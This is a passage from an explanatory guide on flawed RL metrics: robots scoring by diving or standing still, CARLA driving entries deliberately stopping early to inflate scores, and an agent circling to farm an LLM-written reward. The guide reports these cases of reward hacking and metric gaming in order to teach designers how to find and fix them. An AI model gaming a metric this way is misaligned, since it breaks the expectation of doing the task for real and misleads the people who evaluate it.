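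Another option is to start from an example of the right movement. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that humanoids trained on rewards alone often end up using mainly their legs. They started each skill from a single example motion and generated variations to fit obstacles of different sizes, to teach a 90-centimetre humanoid to climb and vault with its whole body.

Novelty search, another option, ignores the score for a while and looks for behaviour unlike anything the algorithm has tried. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found that it did much better on a walking task than searching for distance did. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project by Riley (2015), got the opposite result with a much simpler two-legged figure. Its novelty-search walkers rarely covered more than 20 per cent of the available distance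 and usually fell after a step or two. But Riley gave novelty search a population of 10 candidates, compared with 100 for the distance-based search, so the comparison is weak evidence about novelty search itself.

### Longer episodes and lower measuring points

When the metric is the problem, the simplest fix is a longer horizon. The designer chooses the slowest acceptable gait and sets the horizon well beyond the time that gait needs to overtake the dive, which is 12 seconds at 0.1 metres per second. Longer episodes take more computing time, and with discounting the extra seconds may add almost nothing to the training signal. A dive in the last second can still add up to 1.2 metres, but this matters less as the total distance grows.

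Tracking the feet instead of the torso removes the gain from a plank-like fall, because the feet stay where they are. Gymnasium tracks the Hopper's torso. Riley tested how much the choice matters by moving the tracked point between the ground and the top of the head. The figure was 200 pixels tall and moved at most 15 pixels per step, so with the point at the top of the head, one fall added more distance than 13 full-length steps.

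The average best score fell from 0.73 with the point on the ground to 0.58 with it at the head, but was still 0.71 at three-quarters of the figure's height. Each height had only ten runs, and the scores at different heights are hard to compare because a higher point also adds more distance to any run that ends in a fall.

Moving the tracked point can also open a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues recount how Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and scores rose almost tenfold. The new creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot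 of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

A distance metric that tracks a foot has a similar weakness, since a robot can throw one leg forward as it falls. Tracking whichever foot is further back makes this harder, but a robot could still gain some distance by sitting down with both legs stretched out in front.

Sims made tall creatures collapse before scoring began, so that they couldn't gain distance by falling. He switched off friction and muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, then started the ten-second test. This works for creatures that can have any shape, but a robot that is supposed to walk upright would have to begin every episode by getting up off the floor.

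### Ending the episode at a fall

Early termination prevents a robot from sliding or crawling after a fall, but the robot keeps the distance it has already gained, so the effect on the dive depends on how soon the episode ends. Duan and colleagues ended a Walker episode when the body sank below 0.8 metres or tilted more than 1 radian (57 degrees). If the robot in the example fell like a plank under those rules, its tracked point would reach the height limit 0.89 metres ahead, and the dive would keep three-quarters of its value. The Hopper's tilt limit of 0.2 radians would stop the same fall after 0.24 metres, making the dive worth less than the careful half-metre step.

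Tight limits also forbid some good behaviour. People lean forward when they run or climb, and a robot may need to crouch under a branch. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide to using Gymnasium's tasks with other robots, tells users to set the permitted heights to suit the robot's body. Its example for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, allows heights between 0.48 and 0.68 metres. The lower limit ends the episode if the robot collapses, but the upper limit would also end it if the robot jumped.

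Early termination can cause a further problem if the learning program treats reaching the time limit like a fall. Many algorithms estimate how much reward is still to come from each state. After a fall, the right estimate is zero. But a robot in mid-stride at the time limit could have kept earning reward, so using zero there makes the algorithm undervalue a good stride. Reda and colleagues tested both approaches with TD3, a common learning algorithm, and found that treating the time limit as an interruption rather than a fall improved results significantly, especially for robots that often reached it.

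If the metric is distance divided by episode length, termination rewards diving even more, because it ends the episode when the diver's average speed is highest.

### Paying the robot to stay upright

Many designers add a survival bonus, like the Hopper's upright bonus. In the example, let the bonus be b per second, and let the robot still receive it during the second in which it falls. Over 10 seconds, standing still earns 10b and diving earns 1.2 + b. Standing still therefore beats diving once b exceeds 1.2 ÷ 9, or about 0.13. The table shows the effect of several bonuses, and of replacing the bonus with a one-off penalty for falling:

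| Scoring | Stands still | Dives at once | Walks 3 s, then dives | Walks 9 s, then dives | Walks 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per second | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Bonus of 0.2 per second | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Bonus of 1 per second | 10.0 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Penalty of 1.5 for a fall | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

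With a bonus of 0.2 per second, standing scores higher than the immediate dive but lower than the short walk, so the algorithm can still raise its score by walking. Above 0.3, standing also beats the short walk, and a robot that has learned to balance loses points by attempting anything that might end in a fall. The Hopper's bonus, equal to 1 per second on this scale, is in this range. A longer horizon makes standing even more attractive. With a 20-second horizon, a bonus of just over 0.06 is enough for standing to beat the dive.

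Gymnasium's predecessor gave its Humanoid 5 points for each step it stayed up, so a Humanoid that stood still for 1000 steps scored 5000, minus a small penalty for effort. If it fell forward at the very end, it scored more than 5000. With such bonuses, Mania and colleagues' algorithm found controllers that made the robots stand motionless for the whole episode. They therefore removed the bonus during training and restored it when they scored the finished controllers, so that their scores would be comparable with other researchers' results.

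The bonus also makes pass marks less meaningful. Other researchers had considered the Humanoid task learned when an algorithm scored 2500 or 5280 points. A robot could earn 2500 points by standing still for half the episode, and 5000 by standing still for all of it. Mania and colleagues did not consider these thresholds meaningful for locomotion and used 6000 instead.

Reda and colleagues came to a different conclusion about training. They used TD3 to train a two-legged walker in another simulator, with ten runs each for bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per timestep. They left the bonus out when testing so that all the controllers were scored on the same metric. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walkers fell forward and training had trouble producing even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, they balanced without taking a step.

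The two results are compatible, since the researchers used different algorithms and simulators. Mania and colleagues, whose own controllers always chose the same action in a given state, suspected that the bonus was meant for controllers that choose actions partly at random. Random actions keep a robot moving, so it is less likely to settle into standing still. Reda and colleagues found that robots were especially likely to settle into standing still when the controller chose target joint angles instead of torques, because one fixed set of angles can hold the robot upright.

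A bonus is therefore a setting to tune for each algorithm and a poor basis for comparing them. Testing without it, as Reda and colleagues did, at least keeps a motionless robot from getting credit for travel.

None of the bonuses in the table prevents the last-second dive, because a robot that walks for nine seconds and then falls receives the same bonus as one that keeps walking and also gains an extra metre. A penalty for falling corrects this. In the example, any penalty above 1.2 ranks the immediate dive below standing still, and any penalty below 1.8 keeps the three-second walk above standing still. A penalty of 1.5 does both and also ranks the complete walk first.

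*Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) describes a current reward of this kind, with a large penalty whenever an episode terminates and smaller ones for tilting. If the termination penalty is too large, it has the same effect as a large bonus, since every early attempt at walking scores worse than standing. A robot can also avoid the penalty by starting to topple half a second before the episode's time limit, gaining some distance without hitting the ground in time. Running the simulation for another second or two, and counting any fall in that time, means these falls are penalised too.

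### Setting a target speed

A dive covers ground quickly but briefly, so limiting the credit for speed reduces its value. If the robot in the example gets no credit for speed above 0.2 metres per second, the dive scores 0.2 in its single second, while the gait scores 2.0 in ten. A careful half-metre step at walking pace scores 0.5, more than the dive, so the algorithm can improve one step at a time. However, the metric can no longer distinguish a robot that walks at the target speed from one that can run.

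For velocity tracking, designers usually score the match with a smooth curve. *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross difficult ground, uses this reward for forward and sideways speed:

r = exp(−‖v − v_cmd‖² / σ)

Here v is the robot's velocity, v_cmd is the commanded velocity, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the difference between them grows. With a command of 0.2 metres per second and σ at 0.25, a dive at 1.2 metres per second earns only 2 per cent of the maximum reward. A robot that stands still earns 85 per cent, because its error is only 0.2 metres per second. If the command is 1 metre per second, standing still earns 2 per cent. A value of σ that works for brisk walking can therefore reward standing still nearly as much as walking when the commanded speed is low.

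Other parts of the reward can, in effect, act as a survival bonus. *SSR* also rewards the correct turning rate, an upright posture, a steady torso and the right body height. Together with forward speed, these terms can contribute at most 2.95 per step. A robot that stands perfectly still when commanded to walk straight ahead gets full marks on the other four terms, for a total of 1.95, or about two-thirds of the maximum. Where an obstacle often causes falls, stopping in front of it could easily score better than trying to cross. A designer can check for this in advance by scoring a motionless robot under each command it is likely to receive.

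### Letting the robot get up

A real robot will sometimes fall, and it won't have practised getting up if every training episode ended at a fall. *ReLoco* (2026) therefore trains one humanoid controller for both walking and recovery. The robot earns rewards for following the commanded velocity while upright and for raising its torso after a fall. Penalties for high torque and abrupt movements apply in both states. The training algorithm separately standardises its estimates of how much each action helped for upright and fallen robots, so that the state with larger rewards does not dominate training.

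Without early termination, a robot can again do nothing, now by staying on the floor. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) addresses this by ending the episode with a penalty once a robot has been on the ground for more than 10 seconds. It also changes the rewards in stages as the robot rises, and the last stage encourages normal movement so that the robot doesn't just stand still.

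Ranking controllers by distance creates a new problem once a robot can recover from falls. Suppose the robot in the example learns to stand up in 4 seconds where its torso landed. By repeatedly diving and getting up, it covers 1.2 metres every 5 seconds, or 0.24 metres per second, which is faster than the gait. The gait would never overtake it, however long the evaluation ran, so the evaluator has to count falls as well as measure distance.

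## When a combined score rewards stopping early

A score that combines progress with safety can reward a controller for stopping partway. CARLA is a driving simulator that researchers use to compare controllers. In the 2024 competition on its public leaderboard, the winners of both divisions drove a kilometre or two of each long route and then deliberately stopped, because driving further would have lowered their scores.

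### The driving score in version 2.0

The CARLA leaderboard tests each controller on a set of routes through simulated towns. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for one route as R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80 per cent of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. The final score is the average over all routes.

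This score is also a product, so a car that never moves scores zero. Version 2.0 also added a penalty for driving slowly, which version 1.0 lacked. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) note in *PlanT 2.0* that cars had driven so slowly under version 1.0 that pedestrians became irrelevant. Version 2.0 compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic and applies any penalty each time the car completes a quarter of the route.

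Under these rules, a car could still avoid further penalties by stopping early. If a car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, the leaderboard ends the route and moves on to the next one. This doesn't count as an infraction, so the car keeps the score it has. A car that stops in the first quarter of the route also never reaches the first speed penalty.

### Where the score peaks

Suppose infractions come at a steady rate, and driving the full route would reduce P to q. After a fraction x of the route, P is qˣ, and the score is:

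S(x) = 100 · x · qˣ

The slope of this curve is 100 · qˣ · (1 + x ln q), so the score rises until x = −1/ln q and then falls. If q is above 1/e, or about 0.37, this peak lies beyond the end of the route and the car scores most by finishing. If q is lower, the car scores more by stopping early. With q = 0.01, stopping 22 per cent of the way along gives the highest score, 8.0, compared with 1.0 for finishing the route.

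Two collisions with vehicles on a route are enough to reduce P to 0.36, just below the threshold, and nine reduce it to 0.01.

The peak exists because each extra kilometre adds proportionally less to the score, while a collision always removes the same proportion. On a 10-kilometre route, the second kilometre doubles the distance completed, but the tenth increases it by only 11 per cent. A vehicle collision in either kilometre reduces the score by 40 per cent. Earlier infractions do not affect whether to continue, because they reduce the score by the same factor whether the vehicle stops or continues. A designer can therefore choose a stopping distance in advance, regardless of how the drive goes.

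### Stopping on purpose

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues published a derivation of this kind in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), after entering the competition with TransFuser++, a controller trained to imitate a rule-based driver called PDM-Lite. They defined their infraction coefficient, I, as the factor by which an average kilometre of driving multiplies P, so q on a route of L kilometres is I to the power L. They took L to be about 10.3 kilometres and found that stopping early raises the expected score whenever I is below 0.907. This is the same threshold as before, because 0.907 to the power 10.3 is about 0.37. A controller that hits one vehicle about every 5 kilometres is at this threshold.

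Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.43 for TransFuser++, which puts the peak score at 11.5 per cent of the route, or 1.18 kilometres. Their formula gives a score of 4.2 at that point and 0.02 at the end of the route. Because the coefficient and the route length were both estimates, the team set the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres in the competition.

They also measured the effect of stopping after one kilometre on CARLA's 20 official validation routes, which are in a simulated town called Town 13. These routes average 12.4 kilometres, and each contains about 100 prepared traffic situations. The last column gives the normalised score that they proposed as a replacement:

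| Controller | Route completed | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | 68.5% | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| The same, stopped after 1 km | 11.5% | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| TransFuser++, trained without Town 13 | 50.2% | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| The same, stopped after 1 km | 10.9% | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite | 92.4% | 40.20 | 61.55 |

Stopping multiplied the first controller's driving score by five without improving its driving. The formula's prediction of 4.2 was close to the measured scores of the stopped cars. Its prediction for cars that kept driving was much too low, probably because infractions were not spread evenly and a few good routes raised the average.

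The flaw can also distort comparisons between controllers that never stop on purpose. Without the stop, the version trained on all towns drove further than the version trained without Town 13 and had a better infraction coefficient, but its driving score was slightly lower (0.96 against 1.08). That gap is small, given that identical controllers could differ by more than a point when resubmitted to the leaderboard, but the score still doesn't reflect a large difference in how the two versions drove.

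The winner of the other division tuned its stopping distance on the leaderboard itself. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe a controller that uses only camera images. It tracked how far it had driven and stopped after a set distance, but only once its steering was nearly straight, so that it would not halt in the middle of an intersection and be hit. They reported these official scores:

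| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1300 m | 3.93 |
| 1800 m | 4.49 |
| 2100 m | 6.87 |
| 2400 m | 6.35 |

CarLLaVA beat TransFuser++ by 6.87 to 5.18, a smaller margin than the range of scores in this table. Some of that range is due to chance. When Renz and colleagues submitted the same controller three times at each of the two longest distances, the averages were 5.87 and 5.80, so the apparent peak at 2100 metres may not be real.

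Zimmerlin and colleagues pointed out that no good submission had completed more than 18.1 per cent of the test routes, and concluded that all the good submissions stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". Low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, because a car that crashes and gets stuck also completes little of its route. But TransFuser++ could cover half or more of the validation routes, so its 12 per cent completion in the competition was deliberate.

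### Counting infractions per kilometre

The normalised driving score replaces P with the coefficient I, so it depends on the rate of infractions instead of their total:

Normalised score = R × I

If the car commits infractions at a steady rate, I stays the same however far it drives, so the score rises in a straight line and is highest at the end of the route. In the Town 13 results, stopping early cut the normalised score of the controller trained on all towns by more than half. Because counting by rate makes scores higher overall, Zimmerlin and colleagues also cut every penalty factor to a fifth of its old value, for example from 0.60 to 0.12 for a vehicle collision, which kept the results in a similar range.

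This score works badly on short routes. One vehicle collision in 10 kilometres multiplies the score by 0.12 to the power 1/10, or 0.81. The same collision on a 150-metre route is a rate of almost seven per kilometre, which reduces the score practically to zero.

### The organisers' new formula

CARLA changed the score in March 2025 with version 2.1 of the leaderboard. The organisers wrote that participants were trying to find the best moment to stop instead of completing the route, which went "against the spirit of the leaderboard". They kept the routes and traffic situations the same but advised against comparing scores between the two versions.

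They did not adopt the normalised score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead adds the infractions up and puts the sum in the denominator:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the weight for that type. The weights are 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. If a full route would produce a weighted total of k, and infractions again come at a steady rate, the score after a fraction x is:

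S(x) = 100x / (1 + kx)

Its slope is 100/(1 + kx)², which is positive for every x. The score therefore rises all the way to the end of the route, however badly the car drives. The table compares the two versions for a car that would hit nine vehicles on a full route, which makes q about 0.01 and k equal to 6.3:

| Route completed | Expected collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
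| 10% | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 22% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 13.7 |

### What version 2.1 still permits

The second half of that route adds four or five collisions and raises the score by 1.7 points. Rewarding the extra distance suits a researcher who wants to see how a weak controller copes with a whole route. Someone deciding whether to let the car onto a public road would want the score to fall, because a car that has already hit four vehicles ought to stop.

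A first infraction costs about the same in both versions. Hitting one vehicle multiplies the score by 0.59 in version 2.1 and by 0.60 in version 2.0, and hitting one pedestrian halves it in both. The versions differ in how they treat later infractions, as these scores for a completed route show:

| Vehicles hit | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 41.7 |
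| 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 11.5 |

In version 2.1, the eleventh collision removes 8 per cent of the score, compared with 40 per cent in version 2.0. A car that has hit ten vehicles can therefore make up for hitting another by driving 9 per cent further, instead of the 67 per cent needed in version 2.0.

Controllers tested on the long routes really do collide this often. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, added a collision detector to TransFuser++ and tested several versions in Town 13 with the new formula and no early stopping:

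| Version | Collisions per km | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TransFuser++ | 1.647 | 39.3% | 4.442 |
| Fine-tuned with a basic detector | 1.871 | 36.2% | 4.440 |
| Fine-tuned with an improved detector | 1.609 | 41.9% | 5.069 |
| Trained from scratch with the improved detector | 1.583 | 46.4% | 4.881 |

The version with the basic detector had 14 per cent more collisions per kilometre than the original and covered less of the route, yet the two scored the same. Either the basic-detector version committed fewer infractions of other kinds, or its collisions were concentrated on a few routes, where each extra one lowered the score only slightly. The version trained from scratch had the fewest collisions per kilometre and drove furthest, but came second. Koran and colleagues attribute this to its other infractions, such as breaches of traffic rules. Version 2.1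 also counts total infractions, so driving further gave the system trained from scratch more chances to commit them.

Stopping early can still raise the expected score in version 2.1 if the danger ahead is greater than the danger so far. Suppose a car has completed 80 per cent of a route without an infraction, and the last part includes a difficult junction. Stopping before the junction scores 80. Finishing scores 100 without an infraction and 58.8 if the car hits one vehicle, so stopping is better when the chance of a collision is above 49 per cent. The threshold was 50 per cent in version 2.0, so the new formula barely changes this decision for a careful driver. But this strategy is harder to carry out than stopping at a fixed distance, because the controller must identify the junctions it is likely to get wrong.

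The weights also fix how much each infraction counts relative to the others. Running four stop signs lowers the score as much as hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route perfectly and stops. Reporting pedestrian collisions separately would show the difference between these two cars.

### Which score researchers use

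The old formula has remained in use after version 2.0, perhaps partly because researchers have had to calculate scores themselves. *ETA* (2025) reports that the leaderboard's test server was temporarily closed in December 2024, and Koran and colleagues still described it as inactive in 2026.

*SimLingo* (2025), *SafeDrive* (2026) and *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) all multiply penalties as in version 2.0, although the last also tracks collisions separately. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the version 2.1 formula, as Koran and colleagues do in Town 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues use the normalised score on the long validation routes and the old driving score on shorter ones. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues do the same in *LEAD* (2025).

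Much of this work uses Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres with one hazardous situation each. On such short routes, a car rarely has enough collisions for a planned stop to raise its score, so the old formula's main flaw has little effect. But scores from short and long routes aren't comparable. If infractions multiply the score by 0.43 for each kilometre driven, the old formula gives 88 on a 150-metre route and 0.02 on a 10.3-kilometre one. TransFuser++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive and about 1 in Town 13.

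The driving score can also make a controller look more reliable on short routes than it is. Nguyen and colleagues' best controller, TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, had a driving score of 95.2 on Bench2Drive but completed only 86.8 per cent of routes without an infraction, so the other routes must have scored about 64 on average. A simple explanation is that a car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route still gets 60 points. Nguyen and colleagues instead say that an infraction near the end of a short route has little effect, but the formula takes no account of when an infraction happens.

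Nguyen and colleagues published both the driving score and the normalised score for the long routes. When trained on all towns, TFv6 completed 72 per cent of the Town 13 routes but had a driving score of 5.01, slightly below the 5.10 that the older TransFuser++ got by stopping after one kilometre. TFv6 had a much higher normalised score, 14.65 compared with 2.27 for TransFuser++.

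## Testing a metric on trajectories written by hand

A designer can find many faults in a metric before training a controller. The designer writes down a few trajectories that everyone would rank the same way from best to worst, scores each one, and checks whether the scores give the same ranking. A short description such as "drives half the route, then crashes" is usually enough to work out a score.

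Knox and colleagues reviewed driving research with eight checks, several of which work this way. They looked for rewards with these problems:

1. The reward includes hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that the hints are harmless.
2. It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from people.
3. It tolerates more risk than people do.
4. A controller can learn a loophole in it.
5. It leaves out an outcome that matters.
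6. It counts the same outcome twice.
7. Its designers tuned it by trial and error.
8. Its published description is incomplete.

Each of the first four is a fault in the reward, while the last four are warnings that call for a closer look. Knox and colleagues wrote the checks for rewards, but most apply to any metric that scores a whole run.

### A crash against a parked car

To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that everyone affected would rather leave the car parked. They had examined ten reward functions in detail and could score nine of them, because collisions seemed impossible in the tenth task. The table also includes their scores for a successful trip:

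| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA's original function | 501 | 0 | 1003 |
| Town driving, following turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 175 | −3711 | 550 |
| Town driving, matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1200 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1225 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1358 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
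| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −516 as the crash score, but their formula and their later results both imply about −2342.)

Seven of the nine functions score the crash higher than the parked car. In most of these, the crash scores about half as much as arriving, because the car gains points for speed or progress until it crashes and then loses very little. CARLA's original function gives one point per metre. Knox and colleagues calculate that it deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 points for ending up entirely in the wrong lane.

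The scores depend on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre route when a paper gave no length, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same result. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. For a car that earns points as it drives, discounting would make the crash penalty count for even less, since the crash comes last.

The Hopper's default reward also ranks a short run that ends in a fall above standing still. Whether that is a fault depends on the intended behaviour, because a fall does no damage in simulation but may break a real robot. The designers therefore need to agree on how the trajectories should rank before they calculate any scores.

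If a metric ranks even one pair of trajectories in the wrong order, it has a fault, and the fault is serious if people strongly prefer the trajectory that scores lower. In his lecture, Knox called looking for such pairs "the most powerful method I'm aware of" for finding misaligned rewards. A metric that ranks one pair correctly may still get others wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes using many pairs to measure how often a metric agrees with people.

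### Hints that change the ranking

All seven functions that favoured the crash included hints about how to drive, while the two that favoured the parked car had none. Nine functions make a small sample, and the hints may not be the direct cause. Designers who reward a car for how it drives at each moment may be more likely both to include hints and to write a function that favours the crash.

A hint can also cause trouble by itself. For example, one function's penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A penalty for fuel use also discourages accelerating out of danger, but fuel is a real cost, and if the designer weights it correctly, avoiding a collision will be worth far more than the fuel. Staying in lane has no value in itself, whatever its weight, so a controller that gains points by doing so may be giving up something people want.

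Some kinds of hint come with a guarantee that they will not change which controller is best. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance to the goal with a minus sign, and rewards the change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ equals 1 and the hints over a whole run add up to the final potential minus the starting one. A robot that steps towards the goal and back again gains nothing from the hints, because the second cancels the first. If all runs from a given start end at the same potential, the hints add the same amount to each and cannot change how the runs rank. Knox warns that users often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee. A simpler option is to phase the hints out during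 training.

Of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight had rewards that included hints. None of the eight used a method with such a guarantee, and only two acknowledged the hints.

### How much risk a metric accepts

A metric can rank arriving, staying parked and crashing in the right order and still give a high score to a policy that takes too much risk. In an example from Knox's lecture, arriving scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on the other 10 per cent averages 4, so it ranks above a parked car.

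To find out how much risk a metric accepts, Knox and colleagues calculate its indifference point. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle))

A successful trip covers the whole route and a crash covers half of it, so the distance driven per collision is:

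km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip scores 100 if it succeeds, 0 if the car stays parked and −10 if it crashes. Driving and staying parked have the same average score when the probability of success, p, satisfies p/(1 − p) = 10/100, so p = 1/11. At that point the car succeeds once for every ten crashes. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, it drives (0.1 + 0.5) × 10 = 6 kilometres per collision. Any car that crashes less often than this scores higher, on average, than a parked one.

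Suppose the designer wants driving to score higher than parking only if the car covers at least 500,000 kilometres per collision. That requires 49,999.5 successful trips per crash, so a crash has to score −4,999,950.

The break-even distance has a simple formula if the metric gives a fixed number of points per kilometre, subtracts a fixed penalty for a crash and gives a parked car zero. It is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, whatever the length of the trip. In the example, the car earns 10 points per kilometre. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points but scores −10, so the penalty is 60 and the break-even distance is 6 kilometres. A break-even distance of 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 5 million. CARLA's original function gives 1000 points per kilometre and subtracts about 2 for a crash, so it breaks even at one collision every 2 metres, ignoring a small bonus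 for gaining speed.

Only two of the nine published functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so only those two have an indifference point. That point is 0.11 kilometres per collision for the intersection function and 1.02 for the crowd function.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager crashes. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more raises the risk. The United States allows sober drivers of that age on the road but bans drunk ones, so the two rates give a rough idea of how much risk society accepts.

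Even under the crowd function, the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car. The estimate is crude because it applies one multiplier to a group that may react differently to alcohol, and it leaves out unreported minor bumps that a simulator might count. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2000. The low standard is easier to excuse in the racing game, since nobody meant it to meet road-safety standards.

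The method also works outside driving if the controller has a safe default and a risky alternative. Suppose a legged robot scores 0 for waiting at the edge of a gap, 10 for jumping it and −30 for falling in. Three successful jumps offset one fall, so jumping has a higher average score than waiting whenever the robot falls in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. The designer can then ask the robot's owner whether that level of risk is acceptable.

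### Whether heavy penalties stop the car

One objection to a large crash penalty is that the car will learn not to move, just as a robot penalized heavily for falling may not try to walk. Early in training, when the car crashes on almost every trip, staying still does score best.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a controller that already drives reasonably well, or add hints openly and with care. They also point out that a lenient crash penalty only works for a while. The penalty that discourages crashes without making the car stop depends on how well the car currently drives, so it would have to rise as the car improved. They suggest fixing the true penalty at the level people want and training with a smaller one that gradually rises to it. They left it to later researchers to show that this works in practice.

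The objection only concerns training. If the metric's sole job is to evaluate finished controllers, it can include the full penalty from the start.

The learning software may weaken a penalty that the designer set correctly. Knox warns about clipping, in which the program limits every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Suppose the 10-kilometre trip gives its 100 points on arrival and deducts the 4,999,950 at the moment of the crash. Clipping changes these to 1 and −1, which reduces the break-even distance from 500,000 kilometres to 15.

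### Removing only the bad part

Trained controllers often behave badly in ways that nobody thought to write down. To check whether the metric rewards such behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the observed trajectory's score, then changing the trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad part and scoring it again. If the original scores higher, the metric probably rewards the bad behaviour.

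*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Its reward, written by a language model, included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. We can apply the test by comparing a run that goes straight to the goal with one that first walks a lap of 12 forward steps. The direct run reaches the goal sooner but scores 0.24 points less, unless the reward also penalises time.

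The same test could have been run on the walk that ended in a last-second dive, by replacing the dive with one more second of walking, and on the CARLA cars that stopped early, by letting them drive on.

Some loopholes only limit performance, which makes them harder to notice. In the racing game, the reward fell as the car moved away from the centre of the track. The researchers reported that the car didn't find the best path, partly because it always tried to stay in the centre. The smallest useful test is to change the car's path through one bend and compare the two scores.

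The designer can't always remove the bad part without changing the rest of the trajectory. A car that doesn't cut in front of another will reach the next junction later and meet different traffic. The designer can limit this problem by comparing the trajectories only on the stretch of road around the incident.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions. They suspect that the designers had already noticed any behaviour that exploited such loopholes during training and adjusted the reward to stop it.

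### Missing, repeated and unpublished details

If a metric leaves out an outcome, two trajectories that differ only in that outcome will get the same score. For example, a metric that measures only travel time, not passenger comfort, gives a smooth trip and a violently jerky one the same score if they take the same time.

Counting an outcome twice gives it too much weight. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car. The designer can't just delete one, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest taking the car's repairs out of the collision penalty.

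Other people can't do these calculations from an incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to contact the other nine papers' authors. Such details can change the result. The intersection function deducts 0.05 points per second, so a parked car scores −1 with a time limit of 20 seconds. The researchers who designed it allowed 60 seconds when the driver's view was blocked, which lowers that score to −3. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the break-even distance falls from 0.11 kilometres per collision to 0.05.

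### Tuning a reward until one algorithm behaves well

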